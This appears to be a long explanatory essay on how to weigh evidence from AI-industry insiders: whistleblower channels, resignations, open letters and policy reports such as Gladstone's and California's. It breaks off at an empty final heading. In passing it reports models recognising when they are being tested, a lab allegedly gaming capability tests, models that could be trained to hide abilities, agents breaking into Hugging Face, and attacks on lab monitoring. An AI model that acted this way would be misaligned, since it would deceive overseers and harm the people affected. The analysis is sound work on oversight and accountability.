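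Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one outside. Only four sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked to outside publishers, later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect that so few sought anonymity because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous enough to appear on these lists. Two failures out of four are also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so we can infer very little from them about the general risk.

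All 30 cases involved people who succeeded in reporting, and most of them became well known. The study leaves out employees who said nothing and most of those whose reports had no effect. It is good evidence that people with a valid complaint often suffer for making it, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show that anonymity, rewards or any other feature would have persuaded more people to come forward. None of the cases is more recent than 2020, and the most common industry was intelligence, where leaking can lead to prison. Beri and Baker's recommendations therefore rely a good deal on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record.

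One of these recommendations is that a whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds for a report. This fits AI particularly well, because such doubt is common when a model's dangers are still uncertain. The paper also reports, as a general impression, that whistleblowers were often highly distressed. It cites another study in which half of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry reported stress-related health problems.

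### Paying for reports

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their information, and its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Only four people in Beri and Baker's sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the limited role of money in these cases isn't evidence that rewards don't work. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, but they found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens moral motives.

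One proposal is to pay AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the penalties are very large, because these employees may lose unusually lucrative careers. California's SB 53 currently caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. Even at 30%, the SEC's maximum, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000, less than a year's pay for an engineer earning $400,000. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine to share. An AI reward scheme would need either much larger fines or a separate fund.

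The reward also has to be smaller than the fine. If reporting a violation that drew a $10 million fine earned a $12 million reward, a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the extra $2 million. Rewards will attract some false reports too. Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm if the office reliably rejects them, but if false reports often succeeded, companies would expect to be fined whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the rules.

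### Visits that reveal nothing

Encryption can't hide a report from an employer that controls the computer or has a camera in the room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a physical solution for countries checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty. A verifier secures a building near the developer's offices, and the developer regularly sends all the relevant employees there, one at a time. Every visit lasts equally long, so the developer can't tell from its length whether an employee reported a violation.

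The verifier can also show each employee what the company has declared about their work. An engineer might not know anything is wrong until she sees that the declaration doesn't match the training run she worked on. To protect trade secrets, the verifier and the company agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, and employees can tell the company if the verifier asks about anything else.

This gives more protection than the extra interview slots that Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews, because attendance isn't voluntary. It also takes fairly little time for a single developer. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and one interviewer could see all of them for 20 minutes each in about 12 working days. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it would be impractical for a chip manufacturer with 100,000 employees, which would have to send only the most relevant ones.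 The company might leave someone off the list or send an impostor, but anyone in the group who noticed could report that too.

Equal visits hide who made a report, but the verifier's later questions can still reveal the source. If the verifier asked about a secret test the day after one of the four people who knew about it had visited, the company could guess who had reported it. It would be safer to ask about several subjects at once and, unless the danger was urgent, to wait until everyone had visited. The method also fails if the company confines a violation to a few loyal employees, which will get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

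Outside evaluators who already work inside a developer could try holding a short, compulsory meeting with every member of a team, and they wouldn't need a treaty to do it. Staff could then speak to the evaluators without asking for an appointment.

### A checklist for judging a channel

1. Who reads the report first, and did that person take part in the decision it criticises?
2. Can the recipient stop the activity? If not, how long will it take to reach someone who can, and will that be soon enough?
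3. Does the recipient have to find out whether the danger is real, or only whether the right people approved it?
4. Does the channel cover dangers that break no law, and can the company narrow its scope by rewriting its own policy?
5. Can people report from a personal device and answer questions without giving their name? How many people could have known what the report contains?
6. If nothing happens, is there a deadline, a right of appeal or another recipient?
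7. Could a court enforce the promise not to retaliate?
8. Does whoever runs the channel publish the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation?

If the channel accepts anonymous messages, an insider can test it with a harmless question about procedure and see how long a useful answer takes.

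## Judging what a resignation, open letter or testimony proves

Some insiders bypass all of these channels and post their reasons for resigning, sign an open letter or testify before legislators. Their employer often learns what they think at the same time as everyone else. Before deciding whether to believe them, a reader has to work out whether they are describing something they witnessed, reporting what their colleagues believe, or making a forecast.

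Testimony at a US Senate hearing in September 2024 included a first-hand observation, a report of what insiders believed, and a forecast. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, testified that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have exploited security weaknesses to steal the company's most advanced models. He was in a position to know this, and a security review could have proved him wrong. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the senators that the leading companies seriously intended to build AI as capable as people. The senators could have checked her report by asking insiders at those companies. Saunders also said that such AI could arrive in as little as three years. Nobody could check that forecast at the time, and because he said "could", it will not be strictly wrong even if no such AI exists by September 2027.

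Insiders' forecasts still deserve some weight because insiders see new models before anyone else. But an engineer can know how fast a model is improving without knowing how well governments will respond. The best-known public statements of 2026 contained more beliefs and forecasts than facts the insiders had witnessed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, not that it was fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the dangers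 carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

On 5 October he told the New York City Council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). He added that this "could" end in human extinction. A policy report that said he called extinction likely would be misquoting him.

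Coxon described few events he had witnessed. He told Axios that models recognise when people are testing them, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But he acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. He also said that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His testimony is therefore evidence of good conduct at Anthropic at present, rather than of misconduct, and it is fairly credible because the admission did not help his argument.

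The more informative statement came a day later from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The 10% figure is a personal forecast, but his statement that there is no plan is close to firsthand knowledge, since he would be among the first to know if one existed.

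Anthropic had made no corporate response when The Next Web published its article. Within days, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. At the council hearing, company representatives stressed their commitment to safety, but none could quantify the worst-case risk when the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to do so, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best".

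Menin had asked for a forecast, so even a precise answer would have been hard to use. Dwyer then said OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that it could keep the model under human control. A council member could have asked to see the written case for the model then in training. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, asked which guardrail the companies would resist hardest (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). An answer would have been useful because anyone could compare it with the companies' later lobbying.

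Some sceptics replied that Coxon's warning was old. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before him. Newport recalled in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer's mistake doesn't refute Coxon, but it is a good reason to check how an insider's earlier predictions turned out.

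Others suspected a campaign. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), the researcher Parker Thayer found that accounts of people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes. Thayer argued that these people shared a funding network with the AI companies, and that two of the funders had invested in Anthropic. Musk, who owns a competing developer, called the affair a "psy op". If Thayer is right about the network, it would explain why the posts spread so quickly, but it would have no bearing on whether models recognise tests. It would also mean that the early support was not independent confirmation.

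The OECD's automated monitor logged the resignation itself as an AI incident or hazard in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Researchers who count incidents using that database need to be careful, because their totals would include this resignation alongside actual break-ins.

### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson had a closer view than Coxon of how a company prepares its models for release. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that the company's culture was broken, that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

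Part of Robinson's essay is an argument that readers can judge without trusting him. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. If the failures are no longer small, that weakens the usual defence of trial and error, which is that small failures teach a company how to avoid large ones. Robinson could point to the Hugging Face break-in as an example of a failure that wasn't small.

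His claim about the pace of launches is different because he was there, unlike most readers. An interviewer should ask him which launches left too little time, what the staff skipped, and who decided to go ahead. Even without those details, his criticism is somewhat credible because it reflects badly on documents he wrote.

OpenAI confirmed that he had left and had helped develop its safety reports, known as system cards. It also said it continued to strengthen its safety practices, which could be true even if every launch had been rushed. Headlines calling him a "safety leader" may overstate his seniority, because he claimed to have led the writing of the reports, which is different from deciding whether a model was safe to launch. He left within days of the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, though TechCrunch reported no connection.

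### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, employees of several competing developers published a statement. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

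The statement therefore expresses a belief and a forecast but describes no event at any company. It was new because of who signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. By early August, Willison put the total at 1,324.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises the organisers for wording that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was. Such wording attracts more signatures but makes each one less informative. One signatory from OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while one from Google DeepMind only wanted the option of changing pace, so the total doesn't show how many employees fear extinction.

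Unlike the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, these signatories were also not criticising their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, lists 267 of the 1,134 signatories as anonymous. Some of them may have wanted to hide their names from strangers online rather than from their managers.

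Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google signed. These figures don't measure staff opinion, because of selection bias and because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Some critics dismissed the statement as a product of greed or delusion, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, thought it played down the danger.

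The statement is still strong evidence for the narrow claim that some insiders at these companies worried about losing control of automated research. After July 2026, an executive at one of them could not plausibly tell legislators that only outsiders had this worry.

### Joe Benton's move to METR

Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building. Hubinger had been his manager, and Benton vouched that the 10% estimate was sincere. He also forecast that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years.

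The incidents he cited were already public, so he mainly contributed a second named account of what Anthropic's safety staff believed. He also demanded specific changes, including stricter reporting of near misses and independent checks on whether companies meet their safety standards. Anthropic partly met the second demand in October, when it began giving METR employee-like access.

Benton was recommending the kind of work his new employer, METR, does. He may have chosen METR because he believed in that work, but the overlap is worth disclosing when citing him. A former employee who becomes an evaluator may still own shares in the old company. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and anyone citing an evaluator's report can ask whether that rule covered everyone on the team.

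### Five checks, in order

**Direct knowledge.** Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he could describe how its models behaved in his own work but probably knew much less about how its leaders made decisions. Someone who reports colleagues' beliefs has direct knowledge of them only if they heard those colleagues state them, and the report is easier to judge if readers know how many colleagues did so and which teams they were on.

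A dated document lets other people check an insider's claim. Most people who leave a lab cannot lawfully take documents with them, so not having one is only weak evidence against the claim. They may be able to tell an official that a document exists, who wrote it and roughly when. That is almost as useful as a leaked copy if the official has the power to demand records, and it exposes the insider to less legal risk.

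Hubinger and Benton confirm each other, but they are not independent sources because one managed the other. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a better second source because he works for a competitor. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He is not fully independent either, since researchers at both companies read the same papers and heard about the same break-ins.

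**Motive** comes fourth because a log can prove that an alert happened, whatever someone's reasons for mentioning it. Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares and still held equity in OpenAI, the company he criticised more harshly, so he had little financial reason to exaggerate. Lawfare made a related argument about the 2024 OpenAI resignations, that leaving was a sacrifice because OpenAI was arguably the best place for a worried researcher to work and to raise the alarm. But Hubinger shares much of Coxon's worry and stayed. A resignation that involves sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

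**Consistency with later disclosures.** When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His claim was hard to test at the time. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Fortune later reported that his team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power, and Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, put the amount delivered at 1% to 2%. That fits Leike's complaint well, though the reporters may have got the figure from members of the same team.

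The same check works on executives. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of Altman's September pledge of employee-like access.

### How far a warning should change your mind

An example with invented numbers shows why a specific claim is much stronger evidence than a general one. In it, 100 of 1,000 companies are hiding a serious safety problem. An insider gives a general warning, such as "the culture is reckless", at half of those 100 companies and at a fifth of the other 900. An insider makes a specific claim backed by a document at half of the 100 as well, but at only 2% of the 900, because it is difficult to produce a convincing document about something that didn't happen.

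| | Companies hiding a problem (100) | Other companies (900) | Chance that a company with such a claim is hiding a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 50 | 180 | 50 of 230, or about 22% |
| Specific documented claim | 50 | 18 | 50 of 68, or about 74% |

Both claims are equally common at companies with something to hide, so the documented claim is stronger only because it is rarer at the other companies. If careless readers often mistook innocent documents for damning ones, raising the 2% to 10%, the result would fall from 74% to about 36%.

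A second general warning from someone with independent knowledge would raise the chance of a hidden problem from 22% to about 41%. If the second person was only repeating what the first had said, the chance would stay at 22%. This is why more than a thousand signatures on one agreed text are far weaker evidence than a thousand separate warnings. Silence is also weak evidence, because when nobody at a company gives a general warning, the chance of a hidden problem falls only from 10% to about 6%.

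How much a resignation proves also depends on the claim it is used to support. Coxon's resignation should hardly raise anyone's estimate that Anthropic was hiding a problem, because he did not say that it was. It bears more on whether competition will push careful companies into taking risks, because his experience at two developers is relevant to that question.

### Checking executives against depositions and filings

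Executives rarely face a penalty for giving a journalist a misleading answer, but they can face one for doing so in a *deposition*, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial. Companies that sell shares to the public must file documents with the SEC, and investors can sue if these contain important false statements or misleading omissions.

Tesla's promotion of its self-driving software can be compared with later testimony about it. In 2016 the company published a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself". In 2022 lawyers in a case about a fatal crash questioned Ashok Elluswamy, who directed the software team. He testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice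 runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy.

Elluswamy's testimony showed that the video gave a misleading impression of how reliable the system was, but it did not prove that anyone had touched the controls in the final take. It came from an engineer instead of the executive who had made the claim, and it took six years and a lawsuit to obtain. Lawyers in a deposition also ask only what helps their case, witnesses can say they don't remember, and courts may seal the transcript. Still, by November 2026 AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), and those cases could produce sworn answers about what staff knew before an incident.

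Filings may be available sooner. Anthropic began presenting its share sale to investors in November (Willison, 2026). A prospectus, which describes a company to potential buyers of its shares, has a long section on risks. Lawyers list almost every conceivable danger there, so a warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm is not an admission by the company.

The verb tense can be more revealing. In 2018 Google staff discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' data. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors that the risks it had already described had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A company takes a similar legal risk if it writes that its models "could" gain unauthorised access to other systems when they already have.

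An interviewer can compare an executive's public remarks with the filing on the same subject, such as how much computing power goes to safety work or whether the company can drop a safety commitment without notice. If the filing is worded more cautiously, the interviewer can read both statements to the executive and ask which is accurate.

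## Using insider evidence in a policy report

A policy report condenses what many people said into a few sentences, and the officials who read it usually can't question those people themselves. The best-known report built on insiders' private statements is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan written for the State Department by Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials about AI. It drew on conversations with more than 200 people and urged the government to intervene before advanced AI caused a catastrophe.

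They wanted the government to set interim safety rules, prepare for AI emergencies and pay for safety research. Later, the government would create an agency to license AI development, make developers liable for harm, and negotiate similar rules with other countries. The most drastic proposals were to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

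### The commission and its authors

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing US officials on AI in 2021. By their account in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but thought another department should deal with them. The brothers eventually found officials willing to listen at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles threats such as chemical and nuclear weapons. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to monitor AI too. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

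Gladstone had therefore helped to persuade its client that the study was necessary. This is common in consulting, but here it may have affected who agreed to talk. The brothers had left their previous AI company to work on these risks, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. In a thread quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), Edouard Harris wrote that they started with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and looked for reasons to change their minds. He may well have meant it, but anyone at a frontier developer who knew about the briefings also knew what the brothers thought, and worried employees had more reason than contented ones to accept an invitation.

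Beall left Gladstone to start a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to influence elections, and launched it on 11 March, the day the report came out. The super PAC aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Gladstone told VentureBeat that it had no say in the timing and had taken no outside funding (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*). Even if the two projects were entirely separate, one of the report's three authors was campaigning for the kind of laws it recommended, and readers should know that when they weigh its conclusions.

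The first page of Gladstone's report states that its recommendations "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. An official repeated this to CNN. Many headlines still called it a government-commissioned report, which is accurate but makes it sound more official than it was. A policy writer who cites it should call it Gladstone's report for the State Department.

### Who the 200 people were

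The executive summary lists officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, major cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts at the frontier AI labs". It doesn't give the number of people from each group, so there could have been 20 insiders or 120. Some press accounts made the insiders sound like the whole sample. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) described more than 200 interviews with AI researchers, leading labs and prominent executives, and left out the officials.

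The insiders included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that Gladstone quoted or paraphrased individuals without naming them or their employers. One worried that their lab had what Gladstone called a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain a highly capable AI that tried to escape, although the lab expected to build one soon. Jeremie Harris said many of these people believed they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Without anonymity, they probably would not have spoken, and the public might not have heard about the containment worry.

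Readers can learn little from a few alarming quotations about how common such concerns are inside the companies. Suppose Gladstone spoke to 60 lab employees and only 5% of all lab employees thought their employer was careless. Even if those employees were no more willing to talk than anyone else, Gladstone could expect to meet three of them, which is enough for several disturbing paragraphs. The same paragraphs could also come from labs where most of the staff were alarmed. To tell these situations apart, readers need to know how many insiders Gladstone asked about safety and how many had no complaint.

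Vague quantities also grow as people repeat them. Gladstone used "lax approach to safety" to describe one person's worry about one lab. TIME's headline was about employees at top labs. When Mitch and colleagues cited TIME's coverage in their 2025 study for RAND, they attributed the claim of a lax approach to "former employees", although the article describes one person who was still at the lab. None of these writers needed to be dishonest for this to happen, because the original claim included no number or job title that they would have had to copy.

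### A forecast from five to ten people

In December 2023, Gladstone asked a few researchers at frontier developers how likely an AI catastrophe was in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Gladstone's report called these estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. Edouard Harris later wrote that the team had asked only "5-10" people, and that the 20% figure was "slightly more anomalous".

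With so few respondents, a range mainly shows what the two most extreme people thought. Harris also wrote that those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers "in every case". That might mean people who know more are more worried, but in a group this small the pattern could depend on two or three people. Gladstone could have printed all the answers in one line. To take two invented sets of answers, "4%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 20%" and "4%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 20%" have the same range but would leave very different impressions.

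It is also unclear what the researchers were estimating. In Egan's version, Gladstone asked how likely it was that an AI incident in 2024 would have permanent effects worldwide. In Edouard Harris's thread, the estimate is the chance of ending up that year "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome. Someone could think the world was already on such a path without expecting a disaster before 2025. Krietzberg leaves out the year, which matters because a 4% annual chance compounds to 34% over a decade, and a 20% annual chance to 89%.

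No global AI catastrophe happened in 2024, but this hardly tests the estimates, because someone who said 20% also saw an 80% chance of no catastrophe. Nobody can test the "path" version even now. A forecast is more useful to a policymaker if the question names an event that outsiders could recognise, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage.

### Tracing two recommendations to their evidence

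A reader can check a recommendation by listing the assumptions it depends on and looking for evidence for each. The proposed ceiling on computing power makes sense only if sufficiently large models may be catastrophically dangerous, companies will build them anyway, and computing power is a good enough measure of danger to write into law.

The interviews are most useful as evidence of how the companies are likely to behave. Insiders can describe the pressure to move fast. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media for *Avoiding extinction* that labs were increasingly hiring people more interested in building powerful systems than in addressing their risks. His claim could have been checked against job advertisements without exposing any source. Much of the other evidence about the companies was public. Of the 14 items in the executive summary's bibliography, 11 are statements by AI companies and their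 leaders or news reports about them.

The interviews offer much less support for the claim about danger. According to Krietzberg, the report concedes that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future human-level AI will behave dangerously, and none that it will behave safely. The report relies on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Insiders may understand that theory better than officials do, but their anonymous agreement adds little to arguments that outsiders can assess for themselves.

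Insiders did not supply the threshold either. Gladstone's worked example sets limits so that a newcomer would need more than 18 months to train a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch, under worst-case assumptions. How much warning a government wants is a political choice. Harris and colleagues also acknowledged that better algorithms let companies do more with less computing power, so any fixed ceiling would gradually lose its effect. The interviews therefore support the view that companies would not stop by themselves, but they can't justify a ban at any particular level.

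Gladstone also recommended that regulators not rely heavily on tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities. A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous ability is easier than removing the ability. Gladstone added that an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its tests in this way.

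The evidence supports this recommendation much better. The technical argument shows how cheating could work, and the expert's statement suggests that it had happened at least once. That is enough for regulators to be cautious about tests they can't supervise, though one expert would not have been enough to support a claim that cheating was common. Still, the word "judged" leaves open whether the expert had seen test questions in the training data or had inferred cheating from suspiciously good scores. Training records could confirm that the questions were in the data, so an official who read the report should have asked every lab for those records.

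### Gladstone's claims about lab security

Gladstone used insider evidence best on model theft, because technical staff can see how well their own company protects its systems. The full report states that "many" of the labs' technical staff privately judged the security at "many" labs inadequate against a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Readers learn who held the opinion and what threat they had in mind, but not how many staff or labs were involved. The executive summary names only three frontier labs as examples and TIME lists four, so it is hard to know what "many" labs could mean.

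Gladstone's other documents make the same claim with less support. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), an earlier study for the same client, states in its summary that the labs "largely lack the security measures" to stop governments from stealing their models. It presents this as fact rather than as the opinion of staff. The 2024 executive summary raises the prospect of inadequate security and theft, and for this it cites the 2023 survey, which is by the same three people and so is not a second source.

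Edouard Harris also publicised a "running joke" inside one lab that its poor security was helping America's adversaries more than their own efforts were. The joke suggests that staff talked openly about the problem, but people at well-run companies also joke about their employer's failings. It should therefore carry far less weight than an engineer's description of who could copy the model and whether anyone would notice.

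In April 2025 the Harris brothers extended their argument to data centres in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which warned that China could sabotage the buildings where US companies train their models or steal the models from them. Claims about buildings and equipment are easier to check than claims about a lab's culture, because an inspector can visit the site without learning who raised the concern. Later tests of the labs were partly consistent with the earlier warnings. In 2026 outside testers attacked monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both, but this is far from showing that a foreign government could steal a model.

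The 2023 survey also reported researchers' concerns, some of them private, that systems developed in the next 12 to 36 months might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks, help design biological weapons, and direct swarms of autonomous agents. That period ended in November 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in large, loosely coordinated groups, so the researchers were right to take autonomous agents seriously. But the attack did not cause a catastrophe and is not evidence about biological weapons, so each forecast should be judged separately.

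### Criticism and what became of the plan

Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Gladstone's picture of the labs, but wrote that it should not convince an informed sceptic. His criticism is more useful than that of people who rejected the whole subject, because he accepted the conclusion. Krietzberg reports that other critics objected that the report emphasised human-level AI, which did not exist, and did not discuss present harms. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, found "a lot of hype" in the report but also real threats, and liked the proposals to secure the supply chain.

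Mowshowitz also found the limits on computing power too aggressive. In the report's example, the banned tier started at 10^25 arithmetic operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, whereas TIME described an example ceiling just above GPT-4's level. Gladstone replied that all the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations, because any specific figure would soon be out of date. The executive summary says that regulators should set their own thresholds, but readers naturally treat the only number in a proposal as the proposed number. To avoid this, a writer could work through two quite different thresholds and show what each would prohibit.

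Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. As he expected, Congress had not banned training runs of any size by early December 2026, even after the Hugging Face break-in. It had also not created the agency that Gladstone proposed. When Allen spoke, US policy used computing power to decide which companies had to meet extra requirements, such as reporting. Similar thresholds survive in state laws, including California's SB 53, where they help determine which developers must disclose information.

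It is harder to tell whether the report influenced officials in less visible ways. The State Department did not tell TIME whether it had decided to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone planned to keep briefing Congress and the executive branch. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, policymakers took researchers' reports seriously if someone explained them clearly, but that opinions had since polarised. If he is right, unnamed sources now need better documentation than they did then, because more readers are looking for a reason to dismiss them.

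### California's use of public evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took almost the opposite approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. Three senior academics and policy experts led the work. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report offered principles for lawmakers and took no position on any bill.

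To show that the risks had grown since the veto, the report drew on what developers had published about their own models, including warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic that the models might soon help people make biological weapons. Such statements are a form of insider evidence, and they are fairly credible because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how well its product helps terrorists, though a warning can also advertise how capable the product is.

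The report used other industries as evidence of how companies behave when they know about a danger. Tobacco companies had research on the harm caused by smoking, and oil companies' scientists had projected global warming, long before the public learned what they knew. The report concluded that governments should use an industry's expertise but verify its safety claims independently. These precedents show that companies can hide what they know for decades, but not how often they do so, since historians study tobacco and oil because the concealment was so serious.

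Former insiders also took part under their own names. The draft's 24 listed reviewers include Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The final version has a chapter on the feedback and the resulting changes, so readers can see which criticisms the writers accepted. Gladstone's sources could not have reviewed its report in this way without giving up their anonymity.

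A report built on public evidence can't reveal an undisclosed problem. The report describes "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommends laws that would produce better evidence, including whistleblower protections, safe harbours that legally protect outside evaluators who test models, and a system for reporting incidents. That seems the right response to missing information. But a government that relied only on public evidence in early 2024 would not have heard that someone inside a lab thought the lab's containment was inadequate.

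### From the draft to SB 53

In April 2025 two lawyers at LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, commented on the draft's section about whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, asked for three changes:

1. The draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of legal but dangerous conduct only if the conduct broke company policy. Companies would then have a reason to adopt weak policies. The lawyers proposed protecting anyone who reasonably believes that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to the public.
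2. The draft's overview of existing law left out section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects employees who report lawbreaking. A new law that did only this would add very little.
3. The report should recommend a secure government office or hotline, with procedures for handling reports, sharing them with decision makers and acting on them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, protects some reports of danger even when the company has broken no law or policy. This matches the first request in nearly the same words, but the act covers only certain employees, and the danger must amount to a catastrophic risk, which is a very high threshold. These employees can report to the attorney general, whose office runs a hotline. That meets part of the third request, although a hotline alone doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the reports.

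Bullock and Arnold's comments described SB 53 as a bill protecting employees who disclose "critical risks" two months before the final California report, so the report should not be credited with these protections just because it came out before the act. The report is more likely to have influenced the act's transparency rules, which Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added in July 2025 and presented as following the report's recommendations. Anyone who wants to show that a report changed a law should compare the bill's text before and after the report's publication.

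### Rules for writing the evidence up

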